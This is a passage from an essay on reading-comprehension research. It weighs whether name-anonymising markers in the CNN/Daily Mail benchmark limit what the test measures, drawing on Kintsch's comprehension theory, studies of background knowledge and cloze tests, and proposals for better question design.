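The theory comes from the psychologist Walter Kintsch. Kintsch and Rawson describe several levels of reading in *Comprehension*. A reader recognises the words, works out the grammar and then builds a text base, which represents what the text states. The text base is a network of single ideas, such as "the valves open in one direction", linked where two ideas concern the same thing or one explains another. The reader then combines the text base with prior knowledge to form a situation model, a mental model of what the text describes.

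Kintsch and Rawson give the example "The turtle sat on a log. A fish swam under the log." Readers conclude at once that the turtle was above the fish, although neither sentence states this. They can picture the scene because they know about turtles, logs and water.

Another example is a lesson on the heart, which explains that blood flows from the atria down into the ventricles through valves. Someone who doesn't know how the heart's chambers are arranged might still repeat the sentences by rote, or say they are about valves. Kintsch and Rawson think such a reader has a correct text base but does not really understand the text, and could not draw correct inferences about how the heart works. In their example, earlier parts of the lesson describe the chambers, so a passage can supply some of the background itself.

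In *Children's reading comprehension and assessment*, Walter and Eileen Kintsch imagine two people reading a story about a soldier wounded in the American Civil War. One knows very little about the war and forms a situation model that hardly differs from the text. The other is an enthusiast who recognises the battle, remembers its date and generals, and may treat the soldier as a minor part of a larger story that isn't in the text.

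Entity markers put every reader roughly in the position of the first person. They leave the text base almost intact, and even supply some of its links, because all the names for one entity share a marker. They stop readers from using what they know about the particular people and places. But someone who knows nothing about the Civil War still knows what soldiers and rivers are, and a reader of the anonymised Clarkson report still knows that employers may dismiss people for violence. Kintsch's notion of prior knowledge covers more than facts about named things, so the markers exclude much less of it than the objection implies.

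The knowledge they do exclude can still matter in news, because journalists write for people who recognise the names. For example, the question about the plane crash became ambiguous when markers hid Buddy Holly's name. But much of what the enthusiast adds to the soldier's story isn't in the text, so a test of what someone learned from the text has good reason to leave it out.

### What baseball fans remember

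Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, compared the effects of background knowledge and reading ability. They gave a baseball quiz to all 624 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils at an American middle school. Teachers read the questions aloud so that weak readers would not be disadvantaged. They then used the quiz and a standard reading test to choose four groups of 16 pupils, one for each combination of good or weak reading and high or low knowledge of baseball.

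Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning, divided into five parts. After each part, the pupil acted out the play by moving wooden figures around a model field, then retold it in words. At the end, the pupils summarised the whole account and sorted 22 of its sentences by importance. These are some of the average scores:

| Group | Correct moves (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) | Ideas in summary (of 197) |
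|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Weak readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Weak readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Weak readers who knew baseball retold about two thirds more ideas than good readers who didn't. Knowledge had a significant effect on every measure, but reading ability had no significant effect in a combined test of all the measures. Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge of a subject can make up for generally poor reading.

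According to *Some context on context* (2020), people usually conclude from the study that background knowledge matters more than reading skill. This conclusion reinforces the idea that a knowledgeable reader doesn't need to pay close attention to the text.

But reading ability probably did make some difference. Good readers did better in every column of the table, whether or not they knew baseball. They retold about 19 more ideas than weak readers on average, while pupils who knew baseball retold about 64 more than those who didn't. The 19-idea gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would normally count as significant, but picking one measure out of several makes a chance result more likely. The study's conditions also helped weak readers. The text was easy for their age, they could ask about unfamiliar words, and Recht and Leslie had left out weak readers with very poor vocabularies.

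The pupils could not have remembered the game from the news, because Recht and Leslie had adapted the account from an earlier experiment and changed the names of the teams and players. Some may have recognised the players, but their main advantage was probably knowing how baseball works. They would still have had that advantage if markers had replaced the players' names, since a fan can follow "ent4 singled and ent9 scored from second". The study is therefore good evidence that background knowledge helps people understand and remember a text, but weak evidence that hiding names prevents comprehension.

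### Questions that go beyond the text

Background knowledge seems to help more with some questions than with others. In an experiment reported in *Background Knowledge and Comprehension*, second-grade pupils read a passage about spiders. Those who already knew a lot about spiders did significantly better on questions whose answers they had to infer, but not on questions whose answers the passage stated. In the hand check of CNN, 54 of the 100 questions matched or paraphrased a single passage or sentence, so background knowledge may matter little for those.

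Šuster and Daelemans saw a similar pattern when two adults answered a sample of their questions about medical case reports. Both had a background in linguistics, but only one had medical training. They took about 15 minutes per question, including reading the report. The expert's F1 was 53.7 and the novice's was 45.1. Šuster and Daelemans attribute most of the difference to questions that required inferences from medical knowledge, on which the expert scored 10 points higher. They suggest that a novice has to build a situation model deliberately, while an expert does so more automatically.

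However, the expert's 10-point lead on questions that required medical inferences is only slightly larger than the overall lead of 8.6 points. Unless nearly all the questions required such inferences, the expert must have done better on the others too. With only one expert and one novice, some of the difference may also have come from the two individuals rather than their training. The novice still scored 11 points higher than the best neural reader, so medical knowledge can't explain most of the gap between people and those programs.

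### Measuring one part of comprehension

Hermann and colleagues could reply that they wanted to test only whether a model can read a single document, not everything that goes into understanding. They granted that a practical system should use all the information available to it. In that case, the markers are an experimental control, meant to ensure that differences between models reflect what the models do with the text.

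People who design reading tests for pupils have long tried to control prior knowledge. Pearson and Hamm, in *Assessing reading*, recount that in the late 1960s researchers became concerned that pupils could answer many questions on standard tests without the passage, mostly from what they already knew. They measured a question's "passage dependency" by giving it to some people with the passage and to others without it:

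D = p(with passage) − p(without passage),

where p is the share of people who answer correctly. In the Children's Book Test, people got 81.6 percent of the names right with the story and 52.0 percent without it, so D is about 0.30. With permuted markers, the second term should be close to chance, so nearly all of a reader's score depends on having the passage.

MacKenzie (1981) combined passage dependency with cloze in a master's thesis at the University of Victoria. He summarised a story and removed selected words from the summary. He called this a Passage Dependent Summary Cloze. The CNN questions work in much the same way, with bullet points as the summary, but the markers control more strictly for what readers already know.

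According to Pearson and Hamm, interest in passage dependency faded in the cognitive revolution, when researchers came to regard prior knowledge as a cornerstone of comprehension and began trying to account for it instead of eliminating it. Recht and Leslie did this by quizzing pupils on baseball, so they could compare good and weak readers with similar knowledge of the game. A question-only test can similarly measure a language model's prior knowledge, provided that the model attempts to answer. A designer could then keep the names, but would have to repeat the test for every model, since prior knowledge differs between models.

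The reply justifies using markers as a control, but not the claim that the benchmark measures comprehension as a whole. In Kintsch's terms, the benchmark mainly tests the text base, along with inferences that need only general knowledge. This description is approximate, because Kintsch and Rawson do not claim that readers store the text base and the situation model separately.

### Whether a blank tests more than its sentence

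Another objection applies to cloze tests whether or not they anonymise names. If people can fill a blank using only the sentence around it, their scores don't show whether they connected that sentence to the rest of the passage.

Pearson and Hamm report that in 1982 Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin altered cloze passages by scrambling the order of the sentences, mixing in sentences from other passages, or presenting isolated sentences from different passages. People filled the blanks equally well in every version. Pearson and Hamm conclude that people do not think across sentence boundaries when they fill in cloze blanks. The result shows only that people didn't need to, and they may still use the wider passage when it makes sense.

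Other researchers questioned the method. Markham (1988) explains in *The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German* that Shanahan and colleagues had lengthened or shortened the sentences so that each contained a multiple of five words. William Henk objected that this probably disturbed the links between sentences and made the reading task unnatural. If the ordered text was already less coherent than normal prose, scrambling it would have had less effect.

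Markham avoided this problem by leaving the sentences unchanged. He removed every eighth word from two German passages, but let the spacing vary from seven to nine words in the scrambled versions. College students supplied the exact word for 34.0 percent of the blanks in the ordered passages and 31.0 percent in the scrambled ones. When he also accepted synonyms, the scores were 62.5 and 59.7 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a small effect is still possible.

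Students who knew more German did score higher on the test, with beginners averaging 19.6 percent and advanced students 51.4 percent on exact words. A cloze test can therefore rank people by language ability even if it barely tests whether they can follow a passage. Markham concluded that filling in mechanically chosen blanks is mainly a sentence-level task.

Later studies obtained better results by choosing the blanks more carefully. Gellert and Elbro (2013), in *Cloze tests may be quick, but are they dirty?*, selected gaps that people could fill only if they understood the ideas in the text. They found the test reliable and valid in a study of 204 Danish adults. *Cloze testing for comprehension assessment* (2019) combined mechanical and deliberate deletion and graded answers by meaning. In a study of 2,926 Dutch secondary pupils, this method was as reliable and valid as standard reading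 tests, and sometimes more so. Researchers still disagree, however, about whether cloze items measure more than local comprehension, according to *Clozing the gap*, which analyses 449 blanks from 15 passages.

CNN questions avoid part of the problem, because a reader has to find the right marker in the article. But one sentence is often enough to answer a question, so scrambling the others might matter as little as it did for BERT-large on most of the benchmarks that Sugawara, Inui and colleagues tested. Giving people CNN articles with the sentences scrambled would test more directly how much the questions depend on the whole article.

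### Deciding what a reader should understand

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, argue that designers should decide what a reader ought to understand before they write any questions. Designers more often look for questions that are difficult for current models, which Dunietz and colleagues compare to training as a sprinter by doing whichever gym exercises look hard. They say the CNN/Daily Mail questions cover whatever the summaries happen to state about entities a program can mask, rather than a carefully chosen set of facts.

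For stories, they propose asking where things are, what happens and in what order, how one event causes another, and why the characters act as they do. Their example is a dog called Rover who runs outside, feels the rain and runs straight back in. A reader should know that Rover was in the yard until he went back inside, that it was still raining at the end, and that he went in because he would rather stay dry. These facts seem too obvious to ask about, so tests usually leave them out.

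In a small trial, Dunietz and colleagues wrote 201 multiple-choice questions of these kinds about two stories from RACE, a set of school English tests. Two people averaged 96 percent on the new questions. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 37 percent, compared with almost 82 percent on RACE's own questions. The new questions had deliberately tempting wrong answers, which may explain part of the drop. They also asked for each piece of information in at least two ways. When every version had to be right, XLNet's score fell to 20 percent and the people's average fell only to 93 percent. The trial is too small and XLNet too old to indicate how current models would do, but repeating a question in different words still helps catch lucky guesses and shortcuts.

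A news report is also a kind of story, so the same approach works for the two sentences of the Clarkson report, with the names still hidden:

| Type of question | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Where did ent212 attack ent193? | The sentences don't say |
| Time | In what order did the attack, the investigation and the dismissal happen? | In that order |
| Cause | Why did ent381 drop ent212 instead of keeping him? | An investigation found that he had attacked a producer |
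| Motive | Why did ent193 decide not to press charges? | The sentences don't say |

The original cloze question only requires a program to identify who will not press charges. The program can do this by matching the word "producer", without establishing why ent212 lost his job or that the report gives no motive for ent193's decision. A designer could still ask about both points with the names replaced by markers.

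Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, apply Kintsch's levels to machine reading. In their example, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep, then wanders into a forest. Asking who climbed out tests the surface of one sentence. Asking where she went after escaping tests the text base, because a reader has to connect several sentences and recognise the climb as an escape. Asking what would have happened if her mother had been awake tests the situation model. They think most existing benchmarks don't test this last level well.

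A surface question about the Clarkson report would be who dropped ent212. The original cloze question is meant to test the text base, since a reader should link the unnamed producer in the first sentence to ent193 in the second. A question about the situation model could be whether ent212 would probably have kept his job if the investigation had found no attack. The answer isn't in the report, but a reader can infer it from the reason for his dismissal and general knowledge about employers.

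Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa also draw on psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, for the idea of construct validity, which concerns whether a test score means what people take it to mean. They list six aspects:

- whether the questions cover a wide enough range of skills
- whether test-takers reach their answers by the intended process
- whether the scoring reflects the structure of those skills
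- whether the scores are reliable
- how the scores compare with other measures
- whether the test stands up to adversarial attacks and social biases

They put particular weight on how test-takers reach their answers. In the Clarkson example, the answer "ent193" does not by itself show that a program linked the two sentences. A designer could also ask the program to identify the sentences that support its answer, or reword the question as "The person whom ent212 allegedly struck is X". This removes the clue "producer" but still requires the same link.

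Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa do not insist that programs should read as people do, but designers who let programs use their own methods still have to decide which methods count as shortcuts. Matching the word "producer" is a shortcut if the question is supposed to test the link between two sentences, but legitimate if it is supposed to test word matching.
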